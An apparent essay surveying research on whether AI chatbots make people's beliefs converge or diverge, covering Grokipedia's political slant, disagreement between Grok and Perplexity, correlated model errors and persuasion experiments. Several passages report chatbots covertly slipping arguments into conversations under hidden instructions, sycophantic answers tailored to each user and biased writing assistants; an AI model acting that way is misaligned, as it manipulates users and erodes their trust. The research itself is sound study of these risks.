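Much of Grokipedia closely follows Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of its articles were adapted from Wikipedia's and were on average 90% similar to the originals. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles on heavily edited subjects and found two distinct groups, one that stayed close to Wikipedia and one that diverged sharply. The divergent articles cited news outlets further to the right, especially on religion and history, though they still cited mostly left-leaning outlets.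 Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of its references, while English Wikipedia never cited it.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked at how the two encyclopedias describe American politicians. A classifier estimated, sentence by sentence, whether the author supported conservatives or liberals. For 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, which place them on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), Grokipedia's lean differed from Wikipedia's by roughly

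shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

A conservative at 0.5 moves right by 0.18, a liberal at −0.5 moves left by 0.05, and a moderate Democrat at −0.3 does not move. Grokipedia seems to describe politicians somewhat as their own supporters would. For example, its biography of the Ohio governor Mike DeWine calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia reports only that he signed an abortion law. The classifier can't distinguish an author who shares a view from one who describes it, so some of these shifts may only reflect fuller description.

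In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four AI models judge articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. Even Grok, like its rivals, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though by a small margin. This counts against the expectation that Grok and its encyclopedia would share a separate view of the world.

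Grokipedia's readership is small, at 6.7 million visits in June 2026 by one estimate. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no sign in August that any article had changed since 24 April. They also cite a count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with 25 million for Wikipedia. So AI answers pass a little of this dissenting encyclopedia's content to people who don't visit it. This could be useful, since Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits it with finding obscure details, but it could also spread Grokipedia's mistakes more widely.

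### One picture per country

Divergence may last longer where governments want it. Asmolov (2026) argues in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* that pursuing "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over AI, risks creating "national LLM bubbles". The BRICS countries, which include Russia and China, have called for national models to counter Western dominance. Russia's government has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and China's rules already let its regulator act against foreign services.

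A world like this could converge and diverge at once. The spread of opinion across several countries has two parts:

total variance = average variance within countries + variance between their averages

Suppose people in two equally large countries rate, from 0 to 10, how far one of the countries was to blame for an old war. The variance within each country is 4. The national averages are 4 and 6, which adds a variance of 1 between the countries, so the total variance is 5. Each country's chatbots then draw people towards their own government's account. The variance within each country falls to 1, but the averages move to 2 and 8, which raises the variance between the countries to 9 and the total to 10. The total variance has doubled, even though people encounter less disagreement within their own country.

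The foreign account does little to help people who can't reach it, and they may reject it if they do reach it. Asmolov, of King's College London, describes how Russian state-backed projects use the language of fact-checking to dismiss rival accounts as manipulation. Disagreement often prompts people to check, but a citizen who has come to believe that foreign sources lie may take a foreign denial as proof that the official account is right.

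The blocs may not be rivals on every subject. Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which Russian models censored Chinese domestic politics as well as the war in Ukraine, while Chinese models restricted discussion of Russian politics. So someone in Moscow might not be able to get a second opinion on the Kremlin from a Chinese chatbot. Asmolov acknowledges that this evidence is partial.

As a remedy, Asmolov proposes that AI systems set out competing interpretations instead of giving a single verdict, while keeping verified facts separate from contested ones. He calls the idea exploratory. An obvious difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as contested. The Soviet government, for example, would have benefited if its responsibility for the Katyn massacre had been treated as a matter of perspective.

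### Short questions and long conversations

Matthews responds to the argument from personalisation by saying that few people customise a chatbot heavily. Memory weakens this reply, because it can supply personal context even if the user never tries to customise anything. But he is probably right that much everyday use is impersonal. In the Pew survey, only one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support, far fewer than used them to search for information.

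Agreement is also likely on short factual questions. He and colleagues gave their two bots opposite politics and different news sources, and both still got most headlines right. Koch and Posztos compared 98,013 biographies of all kinds of people and found that Grokipedia's average lean differed from Wikipedia's by only 0.002.

Both sides could therefore be right about different uses. On this hypothesis, AI systems agree when someone asks a brief factual question and drift apart in long, personal conversations. A test would need several hundred people with varied politics and a set of questions with known yes-or-no answers. Each person would put the questions to several chatbots in a new chat with memory off, then in their own account with memory on, and again after an hour's conversation about the subject. If a share p of users hear "yes", the chance that two users picked at random hear opposite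 answers is about

2p(1 − p)

which is 6% when p is 97% and 42% when p is 70%. The hypothesis predicts a low figure in new chats and a much higher one after long conversations, with the answers moving towards what each user already believed. If the figure stayed low throughout, personalisation would not be changing the facts people hear. If it was high from the start, the systems would disagree even without personalisation. An equally long conversation about algebra would show whether length alone was responsible.

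Jain and Park's study of 38 people comes closest to testing whether AI divides people, but it measured how much models agreed with each user. A test of division would have to compare the answers different users get, including what those answers leave out. A chatbot could give a landlord and a tenant the same correct figure for rents but tell each about a different study.

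## Do AI systems agree, and do they make the same mistakes?

Matthews started from a single thread on X, but by then users there had already run something like a mass test of his idea. They can tag Grok, or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity, under any post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected all 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025.

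The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. They strongly disagreed on 13.6%, with one rating a claim true and the other rating it false. The remaining third were presumably milder differences, such as one bot giving a firm verdict and the other hedging.

That is much less agreement than Matthews describes, but these posts are unusually hard to judge. People rarely tag a bot to check something obvious, and a post entered this comparison only if people had asked both bots about it. Leaving out the milder differences, the bots agreed in about 79% of cases. *Fact-check?* got a similar figure by showing Perplexity's search model a sample of posts that Grok had judged in early 2026. Where the model reached a conclusion, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. So when both bots reach a verdict on a disputed post, they contradict each other roughly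 one time in five.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree about such posts too. On a sample of 100, they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. *Fact-check?* cites another version of the research, with 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another (57.9% and 59.3%). Many of these posts evidently have no verdict that every careful person would accept, so a disagreement between the bots doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong.

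Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok that developers use through a programming interface. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and at a rate not significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The bot's standing instructions, its search results or the thread it was replying to might explain why it agreed less often. If so, some of the disagreement between Grok and Perplexity comes from how the companies set up their products, and the underlying models may be more alike than the bots.

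Republicans prefer Grok and Democrats prefer Perplexity, but both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Earlier research found the same pattern among human fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people. Users from both parties also asked the bots about Republicans' posts more often than Democrats' posts.

The bot's brand still affected how people responded to its answers. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew the fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

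### The same wrong answer twice

In June 2025 a false story spread that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after it appeared, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X also confirmed it. Someone who picked two of the 11 at random would have had a 27% chance of hearing the story from both and a 55% chance of hearing it from only one.

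The second of those people has a reason to look further, but only after asking twice. Few users of X will see two bots' answers side by side. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone other than the person who asked. More than three-quarters of the users in the sample had asked Grok only once.

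Readers also cannot easily tell whether two bots relied on the same article. *Fact-check?* found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

X has a separate check, Community Notes, in which users write corrections and vote on them. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports from an earlier version of Renault and colleagues' study that the bots rated as true between 21% and 28% of the posts that Community Notes had judged misleading. Such disagreement can expose errors on either side. But people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived on X, according to research that Indicator describes. AI systems have also begun to write notes, and by January 2026 AI-written notes made up about 18% of those that users rated helpful.

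### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

On a leaderboard run at Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

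When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. For the Stanford questions, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy would match on about 60% of the questions they both missed, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match on about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. One Google model and one from a company called Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

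Some of this matching comes from the tests themselves. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make the wrong options tempting, and one is usually more tempting than the others, so two people who both answered wrong would also match more than a third of the time. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer appear to share an error. This distorts the results most for the best models, because they make the fewest real errors.

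Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Shared mistakes don't account for the whole difference, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and even perfect judges would have rejected them.

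### Choosing a second model

Matching wrong answers do harm only when two models are wrong on the same question. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often this happens. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, another accepts a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

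of the false claims.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models that anyone can download, from five families. By one measure, errors correlated at 0.36 within a family and 0.26 between families. At those levels, a person looking for a second opinion would do better to choose a more accurate model than one from another family. If two chatbots from the same family each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept 4.2% of them. Replacing one chatbot with an equally accurate one from another family would cut that to 3.3%, while staying within the family but halving both error rates would cut it to 2.0%.

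Mixing model families helped even less reliably in the real tests. The researchers mostly used simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families accepted slightly fewer false claims together than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 9.8%), but with another they accepted slightly more (8.9% against 8.4%). When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, the overall figure was higher, at 13.3%.

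All these measurements need an answer key, which nobody has for most of what people ask a chatbot. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so when two models each accept both, researchers can count a shared error without knowing the answer. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It missed cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, as they would if both gave the same consistent false account of a war.

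### When every model is wrong

Comparing models in pairs can give a misleading picture of a larger group. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If the first misses questions 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 and 4, all three get question 1 wrong. If the third misses 2 and 3 instead, every question gets a correct answer from at least one model. In both cases, any two models have exactly one error in common.

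*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but it is far above what independent errors would produce.

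Multiple choice hides some of these failures, because a model that can't produce the answer can still pick it from the options. When Chen gave models a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. This is closer to ordinary use, since people don't usually give a chatbot four possible answers, although the questions are much harder than most.

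These failures are less alarming than they sound, because Chen counted wrong answers whether or not they were the same. If 67 models give 67 different answers to a maths problem, anyone who compares them will know that something is wrong, but not which answer is right. On a mix of easier tests, the best of 15 models answered 92.3% of questions correctly, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. Chen tried several ways of predicting which model to trust on a given question, but they did barely better than always using the best one.

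### Estimates, forecasts and obscure facts

Models' numerical guesses seem to overlap even more. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared small models' rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families. The researchers found likely mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those items barely changed the result.

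*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, though this comes from older research on other questions. Part of any such correlation comes from surprising outcomes. If almost all forecasters consider an election upset unlikely and it happens, their errors are in the same direction, even if they made their forecasts independently.

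*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that better models make more similar errors. It scored how far several models' answers deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were barely correlated (0.12), while those of a group of weaker models were strongly correlated (0.90). But the scores measure how badly a model did on each task, not what it got wrong, and a single pair of good models is weak evidence against patterns across hundreds.

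Shared errors on obscure subjects may be the hardest for users to spot. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems to four models, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%). Very few people could catch such a mistake unaided, and comparing the four models' answers would not have revealed it.

### Questions with many good answers

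A question about how to reduce homelessness has no single correct answer, so researchers look at how varied the models' answers are. Liwei Jiang and colleagues' 2025 study "Artificial Hivemind" did this for a wide range of real users' questions. According to *Narrowing the Horizon*, its two main findings were that a model repeats itself when people ask it the same question again, and that different models give similar answers.

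*Narrowing the Horizon* examines which ideas gain and lose from this. The researchers compared each model in eight downloadable families before and after post-training. They asked for the best or most promising response to climate change in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

Post-training narrowed the answers and pushed the different model families in the same direction. Mentions of renewable energy increased the most, while mentions of alternative economic systems, social or political change, and nuclear power fell. Small, fast versions of current commercial models, such as GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, mostly followed the same pattern, but they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often.

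The study describes renewable energy as almost 45 times more likely to appear in a large post-trained model's answer, but that figure is a ratio of odds. If a topic appeared in 10% of answers beforehand, multiplying its odds by 45 would raise that to about 83%, or roughly eight times as often. The prompts also exaggerate the narrowing, because asking for the best solution in one sentence leaves little room to mention another.

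The researchers repeated the experiment with poverty and homelessness. After post-training, the models were more likely to propose retraining workers or a universal basic income, and less likely to propose reforming pensions or the rules for landlords. Landlords and tenants who asked such a model about homelessness would both be less likely to see changes to those rules suggested.

These answers affect which options people think of, and a reader can't detect that effect from any single answer. None of the answers is an error. Renewable energy is a sensible suggestion, and many of the ideas that post-training removes should be removed.

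### Variety within a model's answers

*What and Whose Knowledge?* provides the best evidence against a general narrowing in what AI models say. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims in models' answers had risen over three years, though what this means depends on their method.

They asked for essays and other informative texts about each of 155 topics, 125 of which concerned famous people or historical events in 12 countries. A language model then split every answer, three sentences at a time, into separate claims. Two claims counted as the same only if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these would count as two. If a share pᵢ of the claims fell into group i, the variety was

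D = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Ten equally common claims give a D of 10. If one claim accounts for 91% and nine others for 1% each, D is about 1.6, because nearly everyone hears the same claim. The researchers also trimmed the samples so that a model couldn't score higher just because the sampling had caught more of its rare claims.

The average D was about 940 without retrieval, and retrieval raised it by about 657, or 70%. The gain was larger for topics from countries where the search engine had found more varied pages (correlation 0.73), so any gaps in the search results carry over into the models' answers. The researchers had searched from the United States, and American topics were among those that gained most. D fell as model size increased, with small models scoring about 219 higher than medium-sized ones and large models about 186 lower.

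The researchers asked their questions in English, and the models' claims covered American topics better than those of any other country. State media cause other differences between languages, but models can lean towards English accounts without any government's involvement, because far more of their training text is in English.

The rise in variety is progress, and it is evidence against the idea that models must become narrower with each generation. It is broadly consistent with *Narrowing the Horizon*, which found that post-training narrows a given model, but that recent commercial models were less narrow than large ones from the previous generation. Both studies found that larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

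But D measures how varied one model's answers are, and rival models could all make the same few thousand claims. The 27 models came from only four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's), so Claude, Gemini and Grok are missing. Different claims also seldom contradict each other. One essay on the Berlin Wall may describe the escape tunnels and another the guard towers, and their readers will still share the same basic account. More variety of this kind gives people more to learn, but it doesn't help them much to find mistakes.

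### Whether more models would help

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether adding more models remedies the problem of relying on a few similar ones when models learn from each other's writing. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among them. Each copy trained on its share and then wrote continuations of passages. The researchers pooled and shuffled all of this writing, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds.

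They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty for predicting real text. A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is about as hard for the model as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

A single model with all the text did best at first but deteriorated quickly. The 16 models started badly, because each had only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, four models did best, but with a model almost three times as large, the best number was 16. Hodel and West's explanation is that a model has little to learn from its own output, which resembles what it would write anyway, whereas another model's output may contain something it has lost.

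Mixing 10% of real text into each round slowed the decline. It helped the single model most, which narrowed the gap, but the best number of models stayed about the same.

The experiment was very different from the real industry. The models were thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and even in the mixed version, the copies had written nine-tenths of the training text used in later rounds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, including any false statements in it, so the results don't show whether the group of 16 would have made fewer factual errors.

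The copies also differed only because each had trained on different text. OpenAI and Google train on much of the same web, and another company that did the same would add little of that difference. Hodel and West's result supports building models on unusual sources, such as a medical archive or a minority language's newspapers, more strongly than it supports adding more general chatbots.

### What a second chatbot is worth

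*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure useful for comparing two chatbots. It is the share of questions on which both give the same wrong answer, out of all the questions that at least one of them gets wrong.

Figures from the studies above give a rough estimate of how often a second chatbot would confirm an error or expose it. Suppose two chatbots from different companies are each wrong on 10 questions in 100, with a correlation of 0.26 between their errors. Both will be wrong on about 3.3 questions, and at least one will be wrong on 16.7. If they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, they will falsely confirm each other on about two questions. Their answers will differ on nearly 15 others, so a user who asks both will be warned about almost nine in ten of the questions where at least one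 is wrong. If errors on yes-or-no questions overlapped as much as the three models' forecasts did, with a correlation of 0.77, the two chatbots would share about eight errors and contradict each other on only about four questions.

Critics are right that the models' errors overlap far more than chance would explain, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that greater accuracy won't remove the overlap. But the overlap is far from complete, and calling today's chatbots a single source overstates it. Matthews's claim is well supported for easy facts, which most models get right. It needs more qualification for disputed posts, where Grok and Perplexity contradicted each other often enough to make asking both useful. On open questions, the models favour many of the same ideas, and a second chatbot may leave out the same ones as the first.

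## Do people come to believe what AI systems tell them?

A chatbot can change what people think on average without making them think alike. Most experiments test persuasion, so they measure the average. Convergence is a fall in the spread of beliefs. The rule from Burn-Murdoch's simulation shows how the two differ, with a variable weight, w, in place of his fixed 0.2:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × the AI's answer

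A person who ignores the answer has a w of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a w of 1.

Suppose a town is arguing about whether a bypass would reduce traffic. Half the people put the chance at 20% and the other half at 80%. They all ask a chatbot, which gives an estimate of 60%, and each person moves a quarter of the way toward it (w = 0.25). The doubters move to 30% and the optimists to 75%, so the gap falls from 60 points to 45, while the town's average rises only from 50% to 52.5%. As in the simulation, the gap would shrink just as much if the chatbot were badly wrong.

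The gap may not shrink if the chatbot adapts its answer to each user. When both groups give the answers the same weight,

new gap = (1 − w) × old gap + w × gap between the answers

A sycophantic chatbot that tells the doubters 10 and the optimists 90 widens the gap between them from 60 to 65. Similarly, in the mathematical model of writing style by Thejaswi and colleagues, systems that each learn from their own user can keep writers' styles different. Unequal trust can also widen the gap. If the chatbot tells everyone 90 but only the optimists believe it, they move from 80 to 82.5 and the gap grows from 60 to 62.5.

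### Ordinary conversations about policy

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured both the average and the spread. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on 65 policy proposals, ranging from a wealth tax to rules for chatbots. Each person then talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and answered the same questions again. Three-quarters discussed the policies, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked about travel. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone.

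About 44% of the people who discussed policy said the chatbot had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on those about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, including any change caused by careless answers.

To judge whether the influence was healthy, Hewitt and colleagues compared it with the results of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, discusses the proposals in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. Organisers survey them before and after. Proposals that gained support in these polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. If the two were unrelated, a match this strong would occur about 2% of the time for the political proposals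 and 1% for the chatbot proposals. The people who had talked about travel showed no such match.

The spread of opinion narrowed in the deliberative polls, where the standard deviation fell by 0.13 points, but widened by about 0.1 points after the chatbot conversations. That widening was not clearly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that chatbots divide people. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed with chatbots. Together, these results are better evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot doesn't bring people's opinions closer.

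This happened even though the six models had almost identical effects on people's views. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the cause, but they didn't test this. The set-up may also have contributed. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the chat box contained an editable draft message asking the chatbot to help participants explore their own views. A model that follows such a request may help people develop opinions they already hold, whereas strangers in a discussion group have opinions of their own.

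### Chatbots with instructions to disagree

Mihm cites *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), a study in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, as evidence that AI is promoting consensus. People in the study moderated their political views after talking to chatbots. But Hruschka and Appel had instructed the chatbots to argue against each person's most extreme opinion. In the bypass example, this is like telling the doubters 80 and the optimists 20, which would cut the gap from 60 points to 30.

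The study consisted of two experiments with 1,035 Americans, on gun regulation, energy, the budget deficit and aid to Ukraine. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, so the researchers compared participants who had discussed these issues with a chatbot with others who had chatted about firefighters. Opinions in the first group moved about 0.3 points further towards the middle, on a scale where 0 is the middle and 5 is either end. This difference was not statistically clear in the first experiment alone, and the researchers measured it only straight after the chat. A chatbot that acknowledged people's views and asked questions made them feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them, but it moderated their opinions no more than a blunt chatbot did.

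In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 made people less confident in their political views when instructed to weaken those views, but had no detectable effect when instructed to strengthen them. This is some evidence against the fear that chatbots will harden people's opinions by agreeing with them, at least over a short period.

The best-known study of this kind is the 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories that Levitz cited. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, and a model then argued against it using evidence chosen for them. Their belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one trial and 1.15 in another, which is very large for a brief conversation. Later results are smaller. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*,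 cite a review of nine such trials in which the average drop was 0.45 standard deviations.

In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried to find out why their 2024 experiment had worked. They ran two more experiments with 2,193 believers, removing one possible cause at a time. The effect survived when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or halved the length of the replies. Even a single message written for the person worked. The effect fell substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. The patience and politeness that Williams admires in chatbots therefore seem to matter less than their ability to find evidence that answers a particular person's reasons.

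Most people don't believe a given conspiracy theory, so talking the few who do out of it makes people's beliefs more alike as well as more accurate. But evidence from a model can only do this for falsehoods that the model classifies as false.

### Persuasive claims, true or false

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest effects on political opinions. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. Compared with a chat about something non-political, AI moved opinion by about 14 points, ordinary people by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had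 chosen the policies and researched them in advance, and the best stood to win £1,000.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Hackenburg and colleagues trace much of AI's persuasive advantage to the amount of information it provides. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much it really had (a correlation of 0.05).

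Costello and colleagues found, encouragingly, that people respond to evidence about conspiracy theories, but people evidently also respond to false claims that look like evidence. If several chatbots make the same mistake and support it with plausible details, their users may find it as convincing as the truth.

All the persuaders on a given policy argued for the same side, so the experiments also hint at whether AI makes people's views converge. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were fairly opposed at the start and 3.7 points among those who were fairly supportive. After talking to AI, 48% of the initial opponents supported the policy. This pattern fits the updating rule, in which people further from the answer move further, though supporters also had less room to move.

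### Writing with an opinionated assistant

AI can also influence people while they use it to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. People with the assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write a paragraph supporting that side, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. They were also more likely to say in a survey afterwards that they agreed with that side.

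*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same in two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' summary of the published version, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. The shift happened even when people didn't accept the suggested text, and warning them about bias made no meaningful difference. Most participants didn't notice the bias.

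*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 writers. People who write with AI spend much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which leaves less for coming up with ideas. They feel in full control because they could change anything.

Writers may also publish an AI's version of their opinion as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote a paragraph and then edited an AI-generated version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. A letters page full of such paragraphs could make a town look more united than it is, even if nobody had changed their mind.

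These experiments show that a biased assistant can move people towards its position. But the researchers biased the assistants on purpose, and the default slant of a commercial product may be much weaker.

### Eight weeks of hints

Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could change people's opinions by slipping arguments into everyday chatbot conversations. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it normally for a month. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was to do this whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. The others kept the normal chatbot. At the end, the researchers had some of this second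 group discuss basic income with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hints would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the conversation would have changed it by about 21.

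The chatbot argued with both supporters and opponents, so this was in effect also a test of whether their views would converge. The results imply that the hints brought the two sides about 0.1 points closer on a five-point scale, while the open conversation brought them about 0.9 points closer.

One reason for the difference is that people seldom saw the hints. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for them, but basic income still came up in only 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the people with the altered chatbot never saw it mentioned. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open argument. Even among people who saw one, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

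Timing may explain some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hints were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a hint in the last 24 hours, the altered chatbot's effect was about 0.1 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. Those people weren't randomly chosen, so this is only suggestive. But in the British experiments, about 85% of AI's effect on opinions had disappeared five to ten months later. If the effect of the open argument about basic income faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations, not much more than the effect of the hints.

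The experiment is reassuring about the risk of a company pushing one political view into conversations about other things. Participants even rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were a little less willing to keep using it.

It is less reassuring about the slow convergence that Matthews and Williams have in mind, which would come from answers to questions people choose to ask, so users would raise the subject themselves. In an earlier part of the same study, which is closer to this situation, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it under a hidden instruction or gave a balanced account. Praise made people's attitudes to social media 0.168 standard deviations more favourable, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

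The writing experiments are consistent with this. Their half-point shift was about as large as the shift from the open argument over basic income (0.49 points) and ten times the shift from the hints (0.05), although most of the writers were unaware of the bias. The comparison is rough because the subjects and measures differ, but it suggests that influence depends less on whether people notice it than on whether they are already thinking about the subject. A slanted answer to a direct question could therefore be both effective and hard to notice.

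### Rare questions, distrust and forgetting

Sceptics have good evidence that people seldom ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of Americans' conversations with Claude, and politics and social issues of all kinds for 5.75%. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have about 30 a year that touch on politics or social issues, including two or three about elections. On Velez and colleagues' own service, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%, so the same person would discuss abortion about once in five years. The people who do raise politics are probably those most interested in it, who tend to have the firmest opinions.

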